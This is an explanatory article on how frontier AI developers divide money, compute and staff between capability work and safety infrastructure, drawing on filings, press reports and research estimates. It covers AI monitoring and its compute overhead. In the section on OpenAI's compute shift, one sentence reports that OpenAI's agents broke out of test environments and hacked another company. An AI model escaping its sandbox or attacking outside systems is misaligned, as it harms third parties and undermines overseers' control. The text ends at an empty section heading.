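# Safety infrastructure budgets and capability spending at frontier AI developers, and why safety spending is deferred

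## What the two budgets contain

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are independent companies. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are part of much larger firms, and xAI, the maker of Grok, merged with the rocket company SpaceX at the start of 2026. Each developer has to decide how much money, computing power and staff time to put into making the next model more capable, and how much into keeping models safe.

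Capability spending is the money a developer uses to make models able to do more. It covers experiments, training runs, data, and the pay of the researchers who work on them. Safety spending is the money used to find out what harm a model could do and to prevent it. A developer also spends money on running finished models for customers, selling subscriptions and paying lawyers. These costs belong to neither budget, but they are included in the total when people calculate what share of a company's spending goes to safety.

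No frontier developer publishes a full safety budget. Outsiders rely on stock-market filings, one set of leaked accounts and independent researchers' estimates. The spending categories in these sources were created for other purposes, so it takes some work to establish what any given number covers.

### Safety infrastructure

Safety infrastructure means the lasting facilities, systems and teams that test models, guard their weights and watch their behaviour.

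Before a developer releases a model, it needs to test whether the model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. This testing happens in evaluation facilities. They need sealed computer environments, where a model can attempt a real attack without reaching a real machine, specialists who write the tasks and judge the results, and enough computing power to run the model through each task many times. Developers have to repeat this work for every new model, and the tasks stop being useful once models solve all of them, because the scores no longer separate a dangerous model from a harmless one.

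A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them has the model without the safeguards that the developer runs around it. Secure weight storage means encrypting the file, reducing the number of people and machines that can read it, logging every access and limiting how fast data can leave the building. The research organisation RAND grades this protection from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5, by the strength of attacker each level should stop.

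Monitoring covers models in use. Software, often a smaller AI model, reads what users ask, what the model answers and what AI agents do on the developer's own systems. It blocks some of this activity and passes some to human reviewers. The usual measure of its cost is monitoring overhead, which is the computing power used for monitoring as a percentage of the computing power used by the workload itself. If a job uses $100 of computing power and monitoring it uses another $5, the overhead is 5%. The cost of monitoring grows with the number of requests, while an evaluation suite costs roughly the same however many users a model has.

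Safety infrastructure is easy to confuse with safety research and product moderation. Safety research produces knowledge, such as a method for training models to be honest or an experiment on how they deceive, while infrastructure has to run every day whether or not anybody discovers anything. Engineers can turn a research result into infrastructure by building it into a working system, but the engineering is a separate cost that can be much larger or smaller than the research. Product moderation removes spam, harassment and sexual content, and social networks paid for it long before large language models existed. It overlaps with safety monitoring, since one filter may catch both a fraudster and a would-be poisoner. A rough way to separate them is to ask whether the need would remain if the model were no more capable than a search engine. Developers would still need spam filtering, but they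 would have little need for a filter that blocks detailed help with pathogens.

Developers publish safety frameworks, policies that tie particular safeguards to model capabilities, so a safeguard may be required when a model crosses some threshold. Lead time is the gap between deciding to build a safeguard and having it work. Deferral means putting off safety spending that the developer accepts it will need. Some of the harm from a deferred safeguard may fall on people outside the company, which economists call an externality. One proposed remedy is a budget floor, a minimum share of money or computing power that must go to safety.

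### Dollars, compute and staff

A statement like "the company spends x% on safety" gives a safety share, which is safety spending divided by some stated total. The share is meaningless without the total, which can be measured in three units.

Dollars are the most complete measure of a budget, because salaries, buildings, contractors and chips all have a price. Developers complain most about lacking computing power, or compute. Headcount is the easiest measure for outsiders to estimate, from job titles and staff pages.

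A safety department's share of a company can vary widely depending on whether it is measured by staff, compute or total costs. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and at its third-quarter pace it was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure and about $70 billion in total. A hypothetical safety department of 530 people, each costing $1 million a year in pay and using another $1 million of compute, would make up 10% of the staff but only about 1.3% of compute spending and 1.5% of total costs. Someone praising the company could accurately quote the headcount share, and a critic could just as accurately quote the compute share. Monitoring can account for a larger share of compute than of staff, since a handful of engineers can run a system that uses some compute on every request.

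Staff numbers are also becoming a worse guide to work done. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. *Leading AI companies*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, lists a finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. An engineer with a large allowance of AI labour counts the same on a staff list as an engineer without one. Nobody outside the companies knows whether capability teams get larger allowances than safety teams, but if they do, safety's share of headcount overstates its share of effort.

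Even compute can be measured in dollars or in chips, and the two measures can diverge because its price varies. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reported that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic used $5 billion of capacity rented on short terms, which the company described as significantly more expensive than capacity under its multi-year agreements. A safety team that kept the same share of the company's chips through such a quarter would cost more without getting more done.

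### Anthropic's accounts

The best public accounts of a frontier developer are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026. The cover gives the responsible development of advanced AI as the company's public-benefit purpose, but the accounts use the ordinary headings of a software company.

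For the six months to 30 June, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* gives revenue of $16.286 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion. Revenue plus the operating loss gives total operating costs of just under $17 billion. About $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss is a non-cash charge rather than spending, mostly from convertible notes that rose in value with the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable because it had $3.9 billion in positive cash flow for the half-year. That is generous, since Anthropic attributed part of the improvement to the timing of receipts and payments.

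The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* describes three main costs. Cost of revenue, at $2.38 billion, covers running Claude for paying customers. Sales and marketing includes the cut cloud platforms take when they resell Claude. Research and development covers training, research, the company's own use of its models, and the staff who do this work.

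The reported research and development figure of $9.74 billion is consistent with the other figures. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic keeps 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, so those items took about $5.5 billion. That leaves roughly $11.4 billion for research and development, administration and anything else, about $1.7 billion more than the reported research and development figure. This check rules out a gross error, but a figure of $9 billion or $10.5 billion would also have passed it.

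Anthropic's $9.74 billion for research and development and $8.945 billion for compute overlap heavily, so adding them counts some spending twice. The sum, $18.7 billion, is more than the company's entire operating costs for the period. Compute is a type of purchase and research is one of its uses, so a chip-hour used by a researcher appears under both headings. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the compute spending went to training, research and internal use, after subtracting the cost of serving customers and up to $640 million for free access to Claude. If the $9.74 billion figure is right, compute makes up at least three fifths of research and development spending, which leaves at most $3.8 billion for salaries, share awards, data and everything else.

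Anthropic's third-quarter figures, released on 2 November, showed a return to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Compute and infrastructure took $18.8 billion of the $34.5 billion in operating expenses for the first nine months of the year, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Subtracting the first half leaves $9.9 billion of compute in about $17.5 billion of costs for the third quarter. Compute's share of costs therefore rose from 53% in the first half to 56% in the third quarter, and it would have risen more without the quarter's $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

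The accounts have no separate line for safety. Evaluation staff and the compute they use presumably count as research and development. Monitoring of customer traffic may well fall under cost of revenue, and the protection of weights could fall under research, administration or the cloud suppliers' bills. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and, as Tom's Hardware notes, does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Readers therefore cannot work out the safety budget by subtracting other items in the accounts.

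### OpenAI, xAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI has not published accounts. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported them from audited documents that he had seen, and he adds that the Financial Times verified the documents independently. The lines for 2025 add up to within rounding:

| | Anthropic, January–June 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
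| Revenue | $16.29 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.38 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Research and development | $9.74 billion (reported) | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | about $3.1 billion in partner fees and marketing | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | no separate figure | $1.57 billion |
| Total operating costs | $16.98 billion | $34 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.69 billion | $20.92 billion |

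One column covers six months and the other twelve, so the proportions are more comparable than the amounts. Research and development made up about 57% of costs in both. The similarity may be partly coincidence, because Anthropic's figure is uncertain and both companies were changing quickly.

According to Zitron's documents, OpenAI also paid Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, $17.2 billion. Of this, $10.59 billion counted as research and development, which Zitron takes to be mostly the cost of training models. That was 55% of OpenAI's research spending. Another $6.05 billion counted as cost of revenue and made up 81% of the cost of serving customers. The other $8.6 billion of research spending covers staff and any compute OpenAI bought from other suppliers, and no published figure separates the two.

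OpenAI's headline loss needs the same care as Anthropic's, because the full net loss of $60.35 billion includes a $41.55 billion charge from revaluing investors' interests when the company changed its legal form. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, puts the loss without the revaluation at closer to $8 billion. That figure is hard to reconcile with the operating loss of $20.92 billion, which already excludes the revaluation, so the operating figures are the ones to use.

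The public record for xAI is thinner. SpaceX filed its own S-1 in May 2026, and The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* puts the AI division's losses at $1.56 billion in 2024 and $6.36 billion in 2025. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Inside SpaceX's IPO filing* explains that this division combines Grok with the social network X and the data centres, so it is not the same as xAI, and its losses reflect advertising sales on X as well as model training. Hargreaves Lansdown also puts AI's share of the group's capital spending at 61% in 2025, which works out at about $12.7 billion, and 76% in the first quarter of 2026.

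SpaceX's capital spending and the expenses of Anthropic and OpenAI measure different things. SpaceX records the full price of chips and buildings as capital spending when it buys them, then expenses the cost over several years. A developer that rents computing capacity records an expense as it uses it. SpaceX also rents capacity to Anthropic, which pays it $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's filing. Adding the companies' figures together to get an industry total would therefore count some machines twice, once in SpaceX's capital spending and again in Anthropic's compute expenses.

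Outsiders cannot separate the compute used by Google's and Meta's frontier laboratories from the rest of each company's compute. Both companies own vast numbers of AI chips and use some of them outside those laboratories, and Google also rents many of its chips to other companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had computing power equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 processors at the end of 2025. Epoch attributes this wide range to uncertainty about how Google and Meta divide their compute among their laboratories, cloud customers and other AI applications. Without knowing DeepMind's total compute, outsiders cannot calculate the share that goes to safety, even if they could count its safety work perfectly.

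### How compute divides

Compute makes up more than half of Anthropic's costs, so how it is divided matters more than the breakdown of any other item. It divides broadly into R&D compute, which is used for experiments and training, and inference compute, which runs finished models, mostly for customers. Epoch AI has further split R&D compute into the final training runs for released models and everything else.

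The second part turns out to be much the larger. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. For each company they took the reported spending as the total and estimated the cost of final training runs from the number of arithmetic operations that each released model had needed:

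cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves, which Denain and Wu put at 15% to 35% for ordinary training. Chip prices ranged from $1.50 to $3 an hour. For example, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations on the chip they assume needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Denain and Wu randomly sampled many combinations of these uncertain inputs to get a range of estimates. They matched each spending period with models released one quarter later, since companies pay for a model months before it comes out.

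Final training runs came to 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. For OpenAI that means roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. The other $4.5 billion went to smaller trial runs, generating artificial training data, basic research and models it never released.

The estimates for the two Chinese companies are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and leaving out the whole Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's figure to 12.2%. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward, the article gives a utilisation range of 5% to 20%, while its appendix gives 1% to 10%. Using the appendix's range would at least double the estimated cost of such training. Denain and Wu also measured spending rather than operations performed, and research tends to leave chips idle more often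 than a final run does. None of this seems large enough to turn a minority into a majority. The frontier figure describes 2024, so it doesn't show whether the pattern still held at OpenAI or Anthropic in late 2026.

Evaluations and safety experiments compete for the large exploratory part of R&D compute. If a developer divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, dedicating the equivalent of a tenth of its final training run to safety would give safety about 1% of R&D compute. A pledge of a tenth of R&D compute would be about ten times larger.

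Epoch AI also published a breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending, with $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference compute out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. These numbers came from press reports of the company's projections, and the S-1 has superseded them. Compute and infrastructure cost $7.3 billion in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic posts USD 80.7B loss despite revenue surge ahead of IPO*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, against Epoch's $6.8 billion. Epoch's figure for total expenses is probably less accurate still. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss for the first nine months of 2025 imply costs of $7.8 billion by the end of September, and compute alone cost about another $2.9 billion in the last quarter, so the full-year total must have been at least $10.7 billion. The $2.9 billion that Epoch lists as "staff" is everything other than compute,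 including rent and marketing, so it can't be used as a payroll figure.

The S-1 figures give a cleaner comparison over time. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 52% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later. Customers did not crowd out research, even though revenue grew fourteenfold over the same period. Anthropic told investors that customer demand exceeded its available compute, so the company was holding back capacity it could have sold.

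Epoch AI's overview estimates that compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and $7.3 billion in 2025, which matches the first rate. At Anthropic's rate, a safety programme with a fixed dollar budget loses three quarters of its share of compute in a year, even if nobody decides to cut it. To keep its share, the programme has to use four times as much compute each year, and a team that grows by hiring will struggle to do that. Anthropic's headcount grew to about 2.7 times its earlier size in the year to September.

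### Work that serves both budgets

An accountant with full access to a developer's books would still have to decide which of the two budgets some of the largest items belong in. A reasonable test is to count an item as safety spending only if a competent developer with no concern for safety would not have bought it. Three cases show where this test works and where it is hard to apply.

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to follow instructions by showing it examples and ratings of good answers. A model that ignores instructions is unsafe, and researchers developed some of these techniques out of concern for safety. But such a model is also unsellable, so even a developer indifferent to safety would pay for nearly all of this training, and it belongs with capability spending. Training that customers do not ask for, such as teaching a model to refuse help with weapons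 or to accept being switched off, is safety spending, though it isn't infrastructure. Developers can mix both kinds of examples in the same training run, in which case there is no natural way to divide the cost.

Interpretability research looks for patterns inside a model that correspond to particular concepts or intentions. It passes the test more easily because its commercial use is less direct, so it counts as safety research. It becomes infrastructure if engineers turn a finding into a detector that reads a model's internal state while the model runs. The indifferent developer might plausibly fund some of this research too, since understanding models better can help people build better ones. But that possible side benefit is a weaker reason to reclassify the work than a product that depends on it would be.

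Finally, every software company pays for ordinary cybersecurity, such as password management, software updates and a team that responds to break-ins. An AI developer would want this anyway to protect customer data and to guard its weights as a trade secret, so it is a normal business cost. Safety infrastructure includes only the extra protection against attackers, such as intelligence services, that a purely profit-seeking company would not try to stop. This extra protection can be expensive, and its cost is hard to observe because the same guards and encryption hardware also provide ordinary security.

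The test is flawed in all of these cases because its baseline can change. If large customers start to insist on monitoring, the indifferent developer would install monitors too, and measured safety spending would fall even though every monitor was still running. A narrow count, limited to costs with no commercial motive, is therefore best read alongside a broad one that includes everything that makes models safer. The two counts can differ widely. Based on the reported figure for Anthropic's research and development, reclassifying one tenth of that spending would change the half-year's safety total by almost $1 billion.

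## How large the safety share is

The most specific published estimate of a safety share comes from Anthropic. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, the company estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July went to safety work. The other public evidence is a remark by an OpenAI executive, a headcount that a business-intelligence firm compiled from public profiles, and an analysis of research titles.

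### Anthropic's 6%

Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists Anthropic's examples of safety work as alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests. Alignment research is meant to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Most of this is safety research, and only the evaluations clearly count as infrastructure. Filters that scan customers' conversations run alongside the models serving those customers, so their compute probably falls outside the R&D total. Protecting model weights takes mostly staff time and equipment, which a compute share does not measure. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the compute as going to "safety monitoring", but monitoring is not among the examples Infobae gives. So the 6% is better read as a share for safety research and testing.

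Anthropic called the figure conservative because, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, it counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. The size of the underestimate depends on how much compute falls in that group. Suppose it was another 10% of R&D compute. Counting half of it as safety would raise the safety share from 6% to 11%, and counting all of it would raise the share to 16%. A narrower definition would lower the share. If only evaluations counted as safety infrastructure, and they made up a third of the safety work, the share would be 2%.

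There is a good reason to count doubtful cases as capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for laws or voluntary agreements that would limit the compute companies use to improve capabilities. They would rather label harmless work as capability work than leave capability work out, because a company facing such a limit would have a motive to redescribe its projects. They point out that the simplest definition that resists this pressure would count everything an AI company does as capability work. The safety share would then be zero by definition, so they try to exempt some safety work without creating a loophole.

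Anthropic was under no such limit in July, but it has a reputation for caution to protect. Its rule for ties gives some protection against flattering labels, but it does not help when a project mainly improves the model and its team describes it as mainly about safety. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor measurements like these, and they could check the labels.

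The compute share probably understates safety's share of effort too. Some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. For example, studying whether a model lies may take only a few thousand conversations with it, while testing a new training method requires training a model.

Press accounts disagree about another figure in the same post, 12%. Soni, Infobae and Business Today present it as safety's share of the compute behind research that AI itself carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead presents it as the share of R&D compute that AI-driven research used, which would make it unrelated to safety. The safety reading has more support. If that reading is right, AI-driven research used at most half of R&D compute,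 because 12% of any larger share would exceed the 6% that went to safety overall. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining research would be 4%, compared with 12% of AI-driven research.

### What 6% might be in dollars

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough conversion into dollars. This calculation is illustrative and is not Anthropic's own estimate. Compute and infrastructure cost the company about $9 billion in the first half of 2026. If R&D compute made up 40% to 60% of that, it cost $3.6 billion to $5.4 billion, and 6% of it is about $216 million to $324 million.

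The 40–60% range is probably too low. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 put R&D at about 60% of Anthropic's compute, and Tom's Hardware estimated that R&D compute for the half-year cost at least $5.93 billion. Six per cent of $5.93 billion is about $356 million, which is still only 2.1% of Anthropic's operating costs for the period. That amount also leaves out safety researchers' salaries and most of what the company spends on guarding weights and monitoring customers.

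The definition of safety affects the spending estimate more than the R&D percentage does. At $4.5 billion, the midpoint of the assumed range, evaluations alone (2%) would come to $90 million. Including all the shared work (16%) would bring the total to $720 million, eight times as much.

The conversion also applies a July figure to a half-year that ended on 30 June, which assumes that the share stayed the same while Anthropic's compute was doubling about every six months. Even for July, one week is a small sample. A training run can occupy a large block of chips for weeks, and evaluation work tends to cluster before a release, so the share in a week depends on what work is scheduled then. If safety work used 6 units of compute out of 100 and a training run then added 50 to the total, safety's share would fall to 4%.

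OpenAI's data include one such swing. On 7 August the company moved its Astra model into higher-security environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the allocation of AI chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models fell from about 25% of the analysed workloads to about 11%, while the total barely changed. A description of OpenAI's priorities based on one week of data would therefore depend heavily on which of the two weeks was used.

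### OpenAI's shift of 5% to 10%

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training towards safety. Newsroom America summarised the interview in *Media Monitor* (2026). Chen gave the size of the increase, so safety's total share also depends on how much it used before. If safety had used 3% before, it would now use 8% to 13%.

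"Computing resources" seems to mean all of OpenAI's compute, including what serves customers. In 2025, about 62% of the company's payments to Microsoft counted as research and development (R&D). If its compute is still split the same way, 5% to 10% of the total equals 8% to 16% of R&D compute, so the shift alone would be larger than Anthropic's entire 6%.

That comparison makes OpenAI look better than it should, because the two companies were probably not counting the same things. Chen also said that OpenAI now monitors all its training runs, not just its released models, and some of the compute it moved may be used for this. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so 5% of its compute would be enough to monitor workloads that use another 25%. A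 developer could therefore report a large shift towards safety without doing any more safety research.

The circumstances of the interview are another reason for caution. Chen was defending OpenAI's record after its agents had broken out of test environments and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had also just paused training of its latest models, which would have freed chips for other uses, and it may not keep the new allocation when training resumes. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to safety research, but Fortune (2024) reported that the company never delivered it.

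Chen had said earlier, in February, that long-term, foundational research took the majority of OpenAI's compute and investment. He was responding to complaints in The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) that such research had become difficult at the company. Foundational research can serve safety or capability, so his answer does little to narrow estimates of the safety share.

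### Counting safety staff

In March 2026 a Bloomberg columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they employed on safety. They declined to answer, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at the four developers. It estimated that the developers had more than 11,000 employees in total, which makes the safety share at most 3.4%.

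Glass.ai defined safety broadly, including work on aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and preventing chatbots from harming users' mental health. This definition covered product safety as well as the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks mostly address. The firm also tried to identify safety workers with generic job titles such as "member of technical staff". It counted fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, schemes that pay people for reporting flaws. Bounty participants are usually outsiders, so counting them as safety staff but not as employees would raise the share.

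Searching public profiles lowers the estimate because it can easily miss an engineer with a generic title and a sparse profile. A count of full-time safety staff also leaves out anyone who spends two days a week on safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told the columnist that the estimates were too low but declined to supply their own, and xAI did not reply. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work, "not siloed into one function", and that Glass.ai's count of 119 people there "materially understates" the real number.

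The companies are probably right that Glass.ai undercounted their safety staff. If it found only half of them, the true share would be about 7%, and if it found a third, about 10%. For safety staff to make up a fifth of the workforce, Glass.ai would need to have missed more than four out of every five. That seems unlikely if only people who work on safety full time count, but less so if everyone who sometimes works on safety is included.

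The numbers also allow a rough comparison of Anthropic with the other three companies. If Anthropic's headcount grew steadily over the year to September 2026, it had about 3,200 employees in March, and its 119 safety staff were 3.7% of them. That leaves 254 safety staff among roughly 7,800 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, or 3.3%. Because the method is crude, the gap is too small to show that Anthropic devotes more of its workforce to safety than its rivals.

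Reorganisations make headcounts harder to compare over time. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that OpenAI has since divided up the group that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. A count of people in named safety teams would fall even if every member kept doing the same work under another manager. A small team can also be effective. The columnist mentions that a core group of about a dozen people, in a company of around 4,000, did most of Google DeepMind's prize-winning work on protein folding.

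### Counting publications

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke estimated the share of three companies' publications that are about safety. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's index of papers, which starts in 2023. He used one of Google's Gemini models to assign each title probabilities of being about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted a title as safety if its safety probability rounded to one, then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the share had changed over time.

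The share of publications about safety fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its output around 2023. He acknowledged that its safety research might have held steady while the people building products became more vocal.

Readers of the cross-posted version raised a more basic problem, that Finke had collected only the posts on Anthropic's main research page, while many of its safety posts appear only on its alignment team's separate website. If Anthropic moved more of its safety writing to that site over the years, the safety share on the main page would fall even if the company published as much safety research as before. Finke accepted the point and said he would probably need to produce a new version. Until then, the downward trend is weak evidence of any change in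 Anthropic's priorities.

Another commenter objected to using publications at all to estimate safety's share of research. Developers rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models, so safety's share of publications can be much higher than its share of research. A company could raise its published share just by becoming more secretive about capabilities. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its frontier models, which lowers safety's share of its publications. The commenter thought answering the question would require data from inside the companies.

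The samples are also small. Anthropic's 86 posts come to about 17 a year. If half the posts in a year were about safety, a 90% confidence interval based on that year alone would extend about 20 percentage points either way. Finke's curve also uses data from neighbouring years, which narrows the intervals, but those for the three companies still overlapped or nearly did. He also gave a short blog post the same weight as a major paper.

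### The measures side by side

| Measure | Share of what | Result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own estimate, 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic's compute for AI R&D | about 6% | Low for safety research, because ties count as capability work; covers one week and probably little monitoring |
| Mark Chen's statement, September 2026 | apparently all of OpenAI's compute | 5–10% moved from training towards safety | Direction unclear; a change from an unknown level, during a pause in training |
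| Glass.ai's count, March 2026 | employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | 373 of more than 11,000, at most 3.4% | Probably low, because public profiles are incomplete; a broad definition offsets some of this |
| Classification of research titles, January 2026 | posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind | High, because companies keep capability research private; low for Anthropic, whose second site was left out, and for Google DeepMind, which publishes much other science |

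Anthropic's estimate deserves the most weight, because the company could see its own workloads and gave a period, a total and a rule for doubtful cases. Safety research and testing there plausibly use somewhat more than 6% of R&D compute. The evidence for OpenAI supports a recent increase but isn't enough to estimate the current level. The staff count agrees with Anthropic's estimate that safety is a small minority of the work, but a company with 3.4% of its staff on safety could easily have quite different priorities from one that uses 6% of its R&D compute for it.

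### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

No comparable figure for safety compute is available for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so outsiders cannot calculate its share of total compute, which Epoch AI roughly estimates. Even one per cent of Google DeepMind's estimated compute at the end of 2025 would have been equivalent to between 10,000 and 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors.

Google DeepMind's safety staff are among Glass.ai's 373, but the column gives no separate number for them. A spokeswoman said only that an extensive team worked on safety across the company. Finke adds that safety researchers he knows there seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. His account is second-hand and limited to people he knows, so it is a reason to ask the company for figures rather than evidence of a low share.

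xAI also appears in the staff count without a number of its own. Meta does not appear there, and Finke left both companies out of his analysis because they had no convenient collection of publications. He does report a common belief among people who work on AI safety that Meta and xAI put fewer resources into it than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The belief may be right, but his data cannot test it.

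### What outside raters can establish

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades developers on their safety practices. Finke calls the index a much better version of his own exercise. Part of its evidence comes from a questionnaire that companies fill in themselves and can decline to answer. For example, the form sent to Anthropic let a company skip the whole section on whistleblowing (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In the space for explaining why a policy was private, Anthropic referred the institute to its transparency website and wrote that it expected to publish more soon.

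Answers like this can establish that a company has a policy, and comparing them can show which companies are more forthcoming. They are much less useful for measuring resources, because a company with two people working on a safeguard can truthfully give the same answer as one with two hundred. A good grade therefore does not imply a large safety share, and a poor one may partly reflect reluctance to answer questions.

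Evaluators with access to a company's internal data can learn more, but they may not be able to publish it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the research organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that competitors could use it. METR was not measuring the safety share, but a detailed breakdown of compute by project would presumably raise the same concern, because it would show rivals which lines of research a company was prioritising. A single percentage for safety would reveal much less.

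### Proposed disclosures

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics to track the extent and effects of automation in AI research. One of their concerns is that automation might speed up capability research more than safety research, where success is harder to measure, partly because a model might hide its misbehaviour. The common view that AI makes the fastest progress on work whose results are easy to check supports this concern, though it is not a claim they make.

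A safety share measured by spending would not show whether AI tools help capability research more than safety research. Suppose safety takes 6% of research resources and capability takes the other 94%, and AI tools double the output of capability researchers but raise that of safety researchers by only half. If one unit of output is what 1% of resources produced before the tools, safety now produces 9 units and capability 188. Safety's share of output falls to about 4.6%, while its share of the budget stays at 6%.

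Several of the metrics could detect this. Companies could compare how much models improve on safety research tasks with how much they improve on capability research tasks. Most existing tests cover software engineering, so somebody would first have to write more for work such as interpretability. Companies could also run controlled experiments that compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. These would be more informative, but they require recruiting and paying skilled researchers. The cheapest option is a regular staff survey asking how much AI speeds up work on different teams, which would rely on people judging their own productivity accurately.

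Other metrics measure resources, namely the number of researchers, the distribution of compute across activities, and compute's share of R&D spending. Chan and colleagues intend these mainly as signs of automation, so the metrics would show a safety share only if a company labeled safety work separately. They also suggest software that tracks how researchers divide their time. This would directly test Anthropic's claim that much of its safety work happens outside dedicated safety teams, although staff might reasonably object to the surveillance. They recommend that governments collect sensitive data, such as the compute distribution, confidentially and perhaps release only industry-wide totals. That would protect trade secrets, but the public could not tell which companies were careful.

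Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company regularly publish how it uses its compute, with an independent auditor verifying the disclosures. Companies would log the chip-hours of every workload and details such as its type, user, model and data, then sort research into work that advances capabilities and work that does not. In their example disclosure, which uses invented numbers, 64% of all compute goes to capability research, 4% to other research and 4% to classifiers that screen for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle.

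This disclosure supports several estimates of the safety share. If all the non-capability research is safety work, safety accounts for 4% of the company's total compute, or 5.9% of its R&D compute, which is close to Anthropic's estimate. Including the classifiers raises safety to 8% of total compute. A useful disclosure standard would therefore have to specify both what counts as safety and which total the share is measured against.

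An audit would also have to be accurate enough to measure a small safety share. According to the full proposal, a company determined to cheat could defeat its basic auditing method, but stronger measures could limit the error to an estimated 6% or so. If that means six percentage points of compute, an auditor could confirm that capability research had fallen from 64% to 20%, but could not reliably tell a 4% safety share from an 8% one.

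## What evaluation and monitoring cost

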